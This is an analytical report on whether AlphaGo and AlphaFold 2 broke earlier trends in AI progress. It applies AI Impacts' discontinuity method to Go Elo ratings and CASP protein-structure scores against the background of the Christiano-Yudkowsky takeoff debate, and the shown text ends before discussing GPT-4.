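# Were AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and GPT-4 discontinuities in AI progress?

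## How to tell a jump from a trend, and why it matters

People often describe AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and GPT-4 as sudden jumps in AI progress. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and in 2020 it finished far ahead of its rivals in the main blind test of such methods. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a large language model, a system that learns to predict text. It did much better than its predecessor on many school and professional exams.

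Whether any of them was a jump depends on what came before. A system can astonish the public and still perform roughly as well as the trend in earlier results predicted. A discontinuity is progress on a metric far above what extrapolating its past trend predicts. Its size is how many years earlier the result arrived than it would have at the old rate of progress.

### The dispute over takeoff

Most of the interest in these cases comes from a debate about AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from being one useful technology among many to transforming the world. People who worry about AI have argued since at least 2008 about how abrupt takeoff will be. Two of the main people in this debate are Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI. They debated it at length in late 2021, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky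 Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes both sides.

Christiano's position, which can be called the rate view, is that AI will advance along measurable trends, which may steepen, and that weaker versions will precede stronger ones. If somebody can build an impressive machine this year, somebody could probably have built a slightly less impressive one last year, and that one would already have been worth a lot. He therefore expects world economic output, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double over some four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. He is less committed to this view than his role in the debate suggests. As Astral Codex Ten notes, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance.

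Yudkowsky holds the jump view, that decisive advances will break sharply from earlier trends. His examples involve thresholds. In a nuclear pile, each splitting atom sets off some average number of further splits. If that average is 0.999, the reaction dies away, and if it is 1.001, the reaction grows, so a tiny change in the design makes an enormous change in the output. He thinks AI that improves AI could behave like this. He also points to human evolution. The steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second brought language, mathematics and eventually spacecraft. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so a large gain may have been available but unused, whereas AI companies work directly on making AI useful and will take easy gains as they appear.

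On a graph of AI performance, Christiano expects each record to sit a little above the last, on a line that may bend upwards. Yudkowsky expects that at some important moment a point will land far off the line. But he adds that progress may turn out to be smooth on a metric somebody picks afterwards, even if the abilities people care about arrive all at once, which makes the graphs harder to use. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose "effective IQ" triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, though the growth rate is the same.

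Christiano also allows that jumps can happen in fields where few people are working, which is his answer when Yudkowsky brings up AlphaGo. So neither a smooth graph nor a single break is enough to show which of them is right. They had trouble finding anything to bet on, and eventually settled for a modest difference over how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The distinction still has large practical consequences. If takeoff is gradual, people will see it coming, and they can test weaker systems and involve governments before the most dangerous ones exist. Many companies and states will then shape the outcome. If takeoff is sudden, safety methods have to be ready beforehand, with little chance to learn by trial and error, and whoever builds the first such system may hold a decisive advantage.

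*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examines arguments for expecting a jump in progress near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The group finds none of the arguments convincing but treats the question as open. It says its view would shift if there were at least one substantial discontinuity in recent AI, on a metric that people had already been trying to improve. AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and GPT-4 are the obvious candidates.

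### Measuring a jump in years

The same group has the most developed method for the job, which it set out in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) and updated until 2020. Its researchers choose a metric, such as the height of the tallest building, and collect the record values over time. For each new record they estimate the rate of progress up to the previous one. They then ask how many years of progress at that rate the new record represents, and subtract the years that actually passed:

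discontinuity = (new value − previous value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

In an example from AI Impacts, the last record is 600 units and progress has been running at 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large.

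If the trend is exponential, the same calculation applies to the logarithm of the metric. If the metric had been growing by a third of one percent a year instead of by 2 units, going from 600 to 800 would take about 86 years, and the discontinuity would be 81 years instead of 95.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the conventions behind the formula. The researchers assume a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly follow another curve. They use the average rate between the first and last points of a period instead of fitting a line through all of them. When progress speeds up, they generally wait for the third point of the faster run before treating it as a new trend, so one surprising result does not immediately reset expectations. They do not count a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress in one go as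 a discontinuity, because the result is exactly where the earlier trend predicted.

A point can lie far from the best-guess line simply because the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to make the line reliable. The last step is therefore for a researcher to judge whether each case lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. There is no formula for this judgement. Cases that do lie clearly outside are classed as robust discontinuities.

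The size of a jump in years also depends on how fast the field was already moving, because the gain is divided by the past rate of progress. A small absolute gain in a slow field can count as centuries of progress, while a fast-moving field needs an extraordinary gain to register a ten-year jump.

### The choice of curve

The Royal Navy's largest sailing and steam warships are a good test of how much the assumed curve can matter, because the records run from 1637 to 1876. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) treats their tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, as a straight line until 1804 and an exponential after that. This gives eleven discontinuities of more than ten years. The largest is HMS Warrior, one of the first two iron-hulled, armour-plated warships, which at 6,039 tons in 1860 was 77 years ahead of the trend.

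The same data also fit a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity at a definite date. Plotted over time, 1 divided by the cube of the tonnage falls roughly along a straight line that reaches zero in about 1869. Against this curve, no warship was more than ten years early, and Warrior's lead falls to nine years.

The contrast is starker for the civilian liner Great Eastern, launched in 1858, which was 416 years early against the exponential and 11 years early against the hyperbola. AI Impacts had no long series for all ships, so it used the naval one as a stand-in. That is reasonable, since the largest ship of any kind three years earlier was only slightly bigger than the largest warship.

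A good hyperbolic fit does not show that the jumps were never real. On a curve that reaches infinity in 1869, no ship of 1858 could be more than 11 years ahead, however large it was. The hyperbola fits the data well up to about 1860 but fails as a forecast after that, since ships did not become infinitely large and 41 years passed before one exceeded the Great Eastern's length. Still, the size of a jump in years depends on the curve used, so the figure is incomplete unless the curve is named.

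### How common discontinuities are

AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years in 38 trends, 39 of them large. It judged only 20 of the 88 to be robust, and 14 of those were also large. Those 14 came from only ten events, because one event can cause discontinuities in several trends.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a ceramic superconductor found in 1987. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500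 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure.

The transatlantic flight is more interesting for the dispute because both men could cite it in support of their view. Aeroplanes had gradually become faster and flown further since 1903, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, their average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner. The record jumped although aircraft had improved steadily, and someone tracking their range could have seen the jump coming.

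About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied (12 of 38) contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. That share probably overstates the chance for an ordinary technology, because the researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of things that might have jumped, partly by offering a bounty, and then picked metrics on which a jump seemed likely. AI Impacts therefore treats its rates as a rough upper bound on the frequency in similar trends. The bound could also be too low, since the data contain errors and some series were too short to catch every break. Even in this sample, large, robust discontinuities averaged only one per thousand years of a trend, though series reaching back to antiquity pull that figure down.

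The frequency of discontinuities also depends on the kind of metric. In Grace's count, trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Measures close to a product's purpose averaged only about 0.3, though there were just six of them, too few to establish a general rule. This fits Christiano's idea that progress is smoother where people are directly trying to make it. Playing strength at Go and accuracy in predicting protein structures surely belong with the measures of purpose.

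### Chess programs and AlexNet

Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither contained a discontinuity of ten years.

The chess series uses Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the share of games the stronger one will win, counting a draw as half a win. For a gap of D points, the expected share is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)), or about 76 percent for a 200-point lead. A given gap predicts the same share anywhere on the scale, so a straight line in Elo means that programs keep beating their predecessors by a constant margin.

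AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list from 1984 to 2018. Progress was very regular, and the largest departure came in 2008, when the best program was four years ahead of the trend. Part of that jump came from hardware. The association moved some programs to a much faster computer at about the time a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the average program on the list gained about 120 rating points, enough to win two games in three against a program at the old average. AI Impacts' page on AGI dates the jump to 2007 and puts it at a little over five years, which suggests how much these figures depend on small choices.

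The list covers 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and it shows no break that year. But the association tests programs on standard computers, so the list excludes special-purpose machines like Deep Blue. It is therefore good evidence about chess software but weaker evidence about what a rich company could achieve by building its own hardware.

AlexNet, a neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012, is the weaker case. Every entrant in 2010 and 2011 had mislabelled at least a quarter of the images, but AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 percent. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, that put it three years ahead of the earlier trend if progress is measured by the raw error rate, four if measured by the logarithm of the error, and six if measured by its reciprocal.

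The earlier trend consisted of two years of results. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so they can't show how much results normally vary, and the choice between three, four and six years is close to arbitrary. The winning error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011, a drop of 2.4 points. At that rate, even a program that made no mistakes in 2012 would have fallen just short of the ten-year threshold. AlexNet's failure to reach it is therefore weak evidence that image recognition advanced smoothly.

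### Level shifts and slope changes

A result far above the old trend line could reflect a level shift, a slope change or both. In a level shift, the metric jumps once to a higher line and may then continue at its old rate. In a slope change, the rate of progress rises and stays higher. Suppose the metric in AI Impacts' invented example has just reached 800 units. On the old trend, it would have taken another 195 years to reach 1,000. After a level shift, it will take 100 years at the old rate of 2 units a year, and the metric will also reach any higher target 95 years sooner than on the old trend. If the rate has also risen to 10 units a year, reaching 1,000 will take 20 years, and higher targets will be brought forward by even more years.

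Jumps and changes in the rate of progress often occur together. Grace counted 15 trends with a relatively sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. In superconductors, for example, the 1987 material was 140 years ahead of the trend, and the record temperature, which had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

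Yet the rate of progress can change without any single advance counting as a discontinuity. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising by 164, but the new records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of the average progress to date. For a forecaster in the 1960s, the new rate would have been far more useful than the size of any one record. The method can therefore miss the kind of change expected on the rate view, which matters for assessing the faster progress that analysts have found since language models began to reason at length before answering.

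## AlphaGo and the earlier record of Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Amateurs move down the kyu grades, from 30 for a beginner to 1, and then up the dan grades, from 1 to 7. Professionals have a separate dan scale, from 1 to 9. A stronger player can give a weaker one free moves at the start, called handicap stones. One stone makes up for about one amateur grade, so people also measure the strength of Go programs in stones.

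### The record before 2015

Go programs had been improving for decades before AlphaGo. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that they had gained about one stone a year over the previous thirty years. Progress was uneven, however. In the Ing Challenge, a contest that ran until 2000, the winning program played strong teenagers for prizes. The handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year but did not fall at all during another three years. A later program, Zen19, gained close to one dan a year on KGS, an online Go server. By 2012 the best programs played at about amateur 4 or 5 dan, which is stronger than most hobbyists but weaker than professionals.

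Grace attributed roughly half of this progress to faster hardware. Doubling a program's computing power added about 100 Elo points, enough to win about 65 percent of games against the same program at half the power, though each further doubling added less. Most of the programs were written by one or two people or by a university group.

The other long record is computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which plots public games between leading programs and people of known rank. At the end of 1997, the leading program, Handtalk, won two of three games against young Taiwanese players who each gave it 11 stones, which puts it at about 6 kyu. Programs took about 15 years to climb the ten grades from there to 5 dan, so on this evidence the rate was nearer two-thirds of a stone a year. The graph mixes several national rating systems, and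 the programs ran on hardware ranging from two-core laptops to AlphaGo's cluster.

Go programmers also changed their methods during the long trend. According to computer-go.info, extra processing power did little to improve Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. Programmers then adopted a new kind of tree search that could use the extra power. In late 2014 they began to try deep neural networks, which proved very effective.

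### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 moves. A typical Go position offers about 250, and a game lasts about 150, so a program can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. The best programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of partly random games from the current position, averages the results, and simulates more games for the moves that are doing well.

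Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, added two kinds of neural network to this search. A policy network suggests moves worth considering, and a value network estimates who will win from a given position. They trained the policy network on 30 million positions from KGS games until it predicted the expert's move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier network. They then had a copy of it play against older versions of itself and adjusted the copy to win more often. Without looking ahead, this copy won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games per move. The best previous network of this kind had won 11 percent. They trained the value network on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the improved policy network had played against itself.

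During a game, AlphaGo explores one line of play after another. At each position in the tree it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the policy network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves to which the policy network gave a high probability, but the bonus shrinks with each visit, so it tries other moves too. It scores each new position as (1 − λ)v + λz, where v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one fast simulated game. Weighting the two equally, with λ at 0.5, worked best. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it visited most often.

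### Results from Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. Silver and colleagues also had it give opponents four handicap stones, and it still won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the two strongest commercial programs. A 77 percent score corresponds to about one more stone, so AlphaGo was between four and five stones stronger than Crazy Stone. This estimate is useful because it comes from handicap games rather than a long chain of ratings.

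In October 2015 a larger version of AlphaGo, running on many machines, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional, by five games to none. No program had beaten a professional without a handicap before. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games, which were played faster. An improved version beat Lee Sedol five months later.

Later versions of AlphaGo were much stronger. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing itself, starting from random moves. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none, using four of Google's AI chips while its opponent used 48. A larger version trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 straight online games against top professionals.

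AI Impacts' method would be the obvious one to apply to these results, but its main list of case studies has no Go entry. Its page on AGI mentions a claim that AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that plays several games, was a discontinuity. AI Impacts says it has not investigated the claim, and wonders whether anyone had previously put effort into making one system play many games. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from human beginner level to superhuman play, which she dates to 2017. She does not calculate a discontinuity, and an average over such a long period could easily hide a jump in the last two years.

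### How many years early

On the day in January 2016 when DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Yudkowsky took the result to be at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, and as evidence against the idea that AI always follows smooth exponentials. He was more alarmed by its implications for intelligence in general, because it suggested that fairly simple algorithms were starting to capture something basic about how human brains learn. He suggested that a similar jump in programming ability might be the next sign to watch for.

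The figure of a decade has a weak basis. Yudkowsky cited DeepMind's paper for it, but Silver and colleagues wrote only that people had believed such a win was at least ten years away. One of the experts who expected this was Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone and knew the field, but even an expert's forecast can be badly wrong about a quite regular trend.

In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano tried to calculate how many years ahead of the earlier trend DeepMind's best Go system was. He first estimated five or six years, then recalculated using Elo ratings. In DeepMind's ratings, "AlphaZero" was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, and he took the earlier rate of progress to be about 200 points a year. By this calculation, DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in about five, which put it 11 years ahead. He subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware used in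 play, and some more because ratings based on self-play tend to exaggerate differences at the top, which left seven to nine years. His final overall guess was about ten years, which he agreed was much more than five.

The system in this calculation is actually AlphaGo Zero, which matters because it appeared a year and a half after the match with Lee Sedol. Christiano was citing a chart in the AlphaGo Zero paper, where Silver and colleagues rate the program at 5,185. A version of the chart from Google DeepMind (2017) puts Crazy Stone at about 1,900, roughly 3,300 points lower. The table applies Christiano's uncorrected method to each version of AlphaGo, treating Crazy Stone's rating as the standard of late 2012.

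| Version | Event | Elo rating | Years ahead of the old trend | Years added by this version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 | 3 | 3 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 | 6 | 3 |
| AlphaGo Master | Won 60 online games, January 2017 | 4,858 | 11 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Published October 2017 | 5,185 | 11 | 1 |

The version that drew worldwide attention was therefore about six years ahead of the earlier trend, before any correction for hardware. DeepMind reached 11 years only after several more improvements. On these numbers, the project as a whole would reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but no single version would.

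None of these figures is very firm. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur dan with 230 Elo points. If the old rate was one stone a year, and a stone is worth 230 points instead of 200, Christiano's 11 years become nine. The totals also depend on the date of the baseline. DeepMind tested Crazy Stone in 2015, and if its rating was the best that other programs could achieve by then, every total in the table rises by about three years. But in that case Go programs had barely improved since 2012, and part of AlphaGo's gain was catching up with the old trend. AI Impacts does not count such catching up as a discontinuity.

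The ratings are at least consistent within the AlphaGo family. AlphaGo Zero won 89 percent of its games against Master, close to the 87 percent predicted by their 327-point rating gap. This doesn't show how either would do against a strong program with a different design, so it doesn't resolve Christiano's worry about self-play.

### Stones and Elo

Yudkowsky objected to measuring the gain in stones. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like if people had measured it in handicap pawns, and suspected that somebody had looked for a scale that made AlphaGo seem predictable in hindsight. He considered the rise from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan in four years an enormous leap.

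His suspicion about the scale has some merit. computer-go.info assumes that each professional grade is worth only a third of a stone, which makes a professional 9 dan like Lee Sedol equal to an amateur 9 dan. On that scale, a 5-dan program gaining a stone a year from 2012 would have caught up with Lee in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat him, so the win was not a jump. But DeepMind's ratings put the version that beat Lee about 1,800 points above Crazy Stone. At 230 points per stone, that is about eight stones, roughly double the distance on computer-go.info's scale.

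Christiano replied that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed Elo difference, and that the graph of earlier progress predated AlphaGo. Both points are fair, and they show that he didn't pick the trend afterwards. But his estimate nearly doubled when he did the calculation directly in Elo. Elo is also the better measure, since Go programmers were trying to make programs that win.

### Hardware, staff and rival programs

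Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in early 2016, before the match with Lee Sedol, that people should be somewhat less surprised by AlphaGo. He wanted the trend in Go performance to be adjusted for hardware, data and staff. AlphaGo's largest configuration used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program, and the version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Brundage noted that changing the hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly from amateur to professional level. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while a rival team at Facebook had one or two.

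Hardware surely accounts for part of AlphaGo's lead, but not all of it. Even AlphaGo's weakest configuration was rated some 300 points above Crazy Stone. At Grace's rate of 100 points per doubling of computing power, a program of Crazy Stone's strength would have needed about 4,000 times as much computing power to match the version that beat Fan Hui, and more in practice because the gains diminish. The version of AlphaGo that ran on a cluster had more than 20 times the hardware of the single-machine version but beat it only 77 percent of the time, a difference of about one stone. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of computation in training, even compared with other AI systems of their time, so adjusting for spending would shrink their lead further.

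Brundage's evidence about rival programs is stronger. Facebook's darkfmcts3, which combined neural networks with tree search, had risen two or three dan in a few months to a solid 5 dan on KGS. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range in January 2016, reportedly after its author added neural networks. DeepMind's comparison left out both, so it overstated AlphaGo's lead over the best alternative. These gains also suggest that progress was speeding up across the field, and that AlphaGo was partly an early and extreme result of that speedup.

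In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the existing trend and predicted superhuman play in four years. Brundage describes this as one year off, with AlphaGo arriving a year late if the win over Lee Sedol counts as the crossing point. But progress slowed after Yamashita made his forecast, and Brundage concedes that an updated version would probably have given a later date. The forecast was also only about when programs would pass the best humans, so it isn't evidence about whether AlphaGo Zero's margin over them was surprising. Most of Christiano's ten years come from that margin.

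Brundage concluded that AlphaGo's reported performance was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend, but that nobody had modelled the inputs well enough to say whether it was ahead of a trend properly adjusted for them. His conclusion still seems right for the version that beat Fan Hui, but "a few years" is too low for AlphaGo Zero, which did not exist when he wrote.

### Whether low investment explains the jump

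Christiano's explanation of AlphaGo, that jumps can happen where few people are working, fits Go well. Go programming made little money, so a rich company could hire a strong team and make improvements that a busier field would already have found. The small teams in Grace's survey support this explanation, as does the smoother progress in chess, which attracted much more work.

Greater investment would probably have brought AlphaGo's result forward by a few years and made progress somewhat more gradual, but much of the timing depended on neural networks and chips that came from outside Go. A thousand processors would have helped a Go team little in 2003, because the programs of the day couldn't use them. Brundage himself thought that AlphaGo's algorithms would not have produced superhuman play on the hardware of ten or twenty years earlier.

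Even if this explanation is right, there was still a jump. The explanation predicts that jumps will be rare in crowded, well-funded fields, but Go was neither crowded nor well funded, so it can't test that prediction. Anyone can say after a surprise that earlier investment must have been too low, so the argument is convincing only where there is separate evidence of low effort, as there is here. Yudkowsky worries that even researchers in a crowded field may be looking in the wrong place. In a passage that Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes, he argues that AlphaGo contained very little new technology and still broke the trend in Go, which would mean that a field can have nearly all the components of a system without having anything that performs nearly as well.

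### Smooth inside DeepMind, sudden outside

Another partial defense of the rate view is that AlphaGo improved gradually inside DeepMind and looked sudden only because the company published few snapshots. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's learning progressed smoothly throughout training. But after 36 hours of training it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, so smooth progress would be little help to anyone who needs months to respond.

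Progress between designs was less smooth. The AlphaGo Zero paper partly answers a question raised on Issawiki about how good DeepMind's second-best attempt was. When Silver and colleagues compared network designs on the same training data, switching to a newer type of network raised AlphaGo's rating by more than 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. At the old rate of 200 points a year, each change equaled about three years of progress, so even an observer with full access to the lab would have seen some large steps.

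DeepMind's staff could test weaker versions and anticipate each improvement, so they had the chance to learn by trial and error, as a gradual takeoff is supposed to allow. Everyone else had much less warning. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, but DeepMind didn't announce the result until late January 2016, about six weeks before the match with Lee Sedol.

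## AlphaFold 2 and the earlier record of protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does. Biologists can read a chain's sequence fairly easily, but finding its shape takes an experiment, such as scattering X-rays from a crystal of the protein. Unlike computer Go, the prediction of protein structures from sequences has had a shared public test since 1994, so AlphaFold 2 is easier to compare with earlier methods than AlphaGo is.

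### The blind test and its score

Research groups test their prediction methods every two years at CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved or are about to solve but have not made public, so competitors can't tune their methods to the answers. The organisers send out the sequences, and research groups typically have three weeks to return their predictions. Independent assessors then compare these with the experimental structures.

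The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. It uses one backbone atom from each amino acid and asks how many of these atoms a prediction puts close to the right place:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

P1 is the largest percentage of a prediction's atoms that can be brought within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their experimental positions by laying one structure over the other. P2, P4 and P8 are the corresponding percentages for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. A prediction with 40 percent of its atoms within 1 ångström, 60 percent within 2, 80 percent within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 70.

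Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who has competed in CASP, gives a rough guide to the scale in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random predictions score about 20, predictions with the right overall fold about 50, and those with an accurate fold about 70. Scores rise above 90 only when the small details are right too. A score of 100 is very unlikely because the experimental structures also contain errors.

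CASP also sorts its targets by difficulty. The easiest closely resemble proteins with known structures, which a program can use as templates. The hardest, called free-modelling targets, have no detectable relatives among the known structures. A borderline class has only remote relatives.

### Scores up to 2018

Progress on free modelling was uneven. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), AlQuraishi describes about ten years of near-stagnation before CASP10 in 2012, a slight improvement at CASP11 and a large one at CASP12 in 2016. DeepMind first entered at CASP13 in 2018, and AlphaFold 1 took first place in free modelling. AlQuraishi calculated that the best score had risen about 1.8 times as much as in an average round since CASP10. The second-best group had improved by almost exactly the average amount.

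Published figures for these rounds differ because they cover different targets and different sets of predictions.

| Round | GDT_TS | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| CASP12 (2016) | about 40 | Mean for the leading group, free modelling |
| CASP13 (2018) | about 58 | Mean for AlphaFold 1, free modelling |
| CASP13 (2018) | 62 | Mean of the top models from all groups, free modelling and borderline |
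| CASP14 (2020) | 66.5 | Mean of the top first-choice models from groups other than DeepMind, free modelling and borderline |
| CASP14 (2020) | 84.6 | Mean for AlphaFold 2's first-choice models, free modelling and borderline |
| CASP14 (2020) | 92.4 | Median for AlphaFold 2, all targets |

The first two figures are the weakest. They come from *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, a blogger's summary of AlQuraishi's post (automatic-ally, 2018). They do fit AlQuraishi's calculation, since a gain of 18 points at 1.8 times the usual pace implies a usual pace of 10 points per round. The next three come from *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021) and are the best basis for comparing CASP13 with CASP14.

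### AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

The median of 92.4 covers 92 protein domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2 scored above 90, about as accurate as an experiment, on 58 of them. In the assessors' ranking, its summed z-score was 244.0, compared with 90.8 for the next group. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which an entry beats the average entry on the same target. The total therefore measures AlphaFold 2's lead over its rivals in 2020, but not over the earlier trend.

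On the hard targets, where there was most room to improve, the field as a whole, including DeepMind, scored 62. Two years later, the rest of the field had reached only 66.5, while AlphaFold 2 scored 84.6. For one coronavirus protein, ORF8, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 and the next best group scored 43.

Target difficulty also affected accuracy much less at CASP14 than in earlier rounds, when accuracy fell sharply on proteins without known relatives. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the best scores fell only from about 95 on the easiest targets to about 85 on the hardest. Errors in the experimental structures, which tended to be least precise for the hardest proteins, may explain some of that gap.

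### What was new in the method

AlphaFold 2 still relied on an old idea about evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so comparing the sequences of related proteins suggests which pairs are close together. Researchers proposed using this in 1994, but from 2000 to 2014 only about 20 percent of their most confident predictions of long-range contacts were right. Better statistical methods raised this to nearly 50 percent in 2016, and deep learning raised it to about 70 percent in 2018. AlphaFold 1 went further by predicting a range of likely distances for each pair, then adjusting the chain until it fitted them. Another researcher, Jinbo Xu, had independently developed distance prediction.

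These earlier methods reduced the related sequences to statistics about pairs of positions before passing them to the neural network, and a separate procedure then built the structure. AlphaFold 2 processes the aligned sequences directly. Its Evoformer network repeatedly updates its representations of the sequences and the pairs using attention, a technique that lets a network relate distant parts of its input. A second module turns the result into atomic coordinates, and the system runs its output back through the network several times to refine it. Because the whole system is one network, DeepMind could train every part to improve the final structure. AlQuraishi and another group had already built such end-to-end systems, but theirs used less evolutionary information and could not compete with the best methods.

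### How many years early

AI Impacts' investigation did not cover protein structure, so the following calculation is this report's own illustration of the method. It estimates when the earlier trend would have reached 84.6, AlphaFold 2's mean score on hard targets.

If the trend ends before DeepMind entered, it starts from a score of 40 in 2016 and rises 5 points a year. At that rate, AlphaFold 2 made nine years of progress in four, so it came about five years early. If the trend includes CASP13, it starts from 58 in 2018, and the average rate since 2012 rises to 6.3 points a year. AlphaFold 2 then came only about two years early, because the trend already includes AlphaFold 1's gains.

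A published projection supports the lower figure. In a 2018 post, AlQuraishi suggested that the mean score might reach about 85 in four years if the trend including AlphaFold 1 continued. He changed the estimate to about five years in a later version of the post, *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019). The score took two years to reach that level.

Both estimates start the trend in 2012, and the stagnant decade before that changes the answer a great deal:

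| Trend | Points per year | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2016 | 5 | 5 |
| 2012 to 2018 | 6.3 | 2 |
| 2002 to 2016, including the flat decade | 1.4 | 27 |
| 2002 to 2018, including the flat decade | 2.4 | 9 |

AI Impacts usually waits for a third fast result before accepting a new trend, which would favour the longer trends. But measured against those, AlphaFold 1 is about 11 years early and passes the ten-year threshold, while AlphaFold 2 just misses it, which is odd because AlphaFold 2 gained more points in the same time. The shorter trends seem more sensible, since evolutionary methods had given researchers a good reason to expect faster progress.

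On the shorter trends, however, the ceiling of 100 makes a ten-year jump impossible. Even perfect predictions in 2020 would have been only eight years ahead of trend by the first calculation and under five by the second. Using raw points also gives equal weight to the steps from 40 to 50 and from 85 to 95, though the second is surely harder. If the calculation uses the logarithm of the distance from 100 instead, the estimates rise from five and two years to about 15 and seven. These figures are less reliable because they depend on a 2012 score of about 20, calculated backwards from the average rate. That score is probably too low, since it is no better than random guessing.

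The targets also change between rounds. *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, by the 2018 assessors Abriata and Dal Peraro, warns that the definition of free modelling may vary from year to year, though it rates CASP12 and CASP13 as about equally difficult. The organisers judged the CASP14 targets harder than those in the previous few rounds, so easier targets can't explain AlphaFold 2's score. The calculation also mixes free-modelling scores for the earlier years with a 2020 score that includes borderline targets, which probably makes AlphaFold 2 look slightly better.

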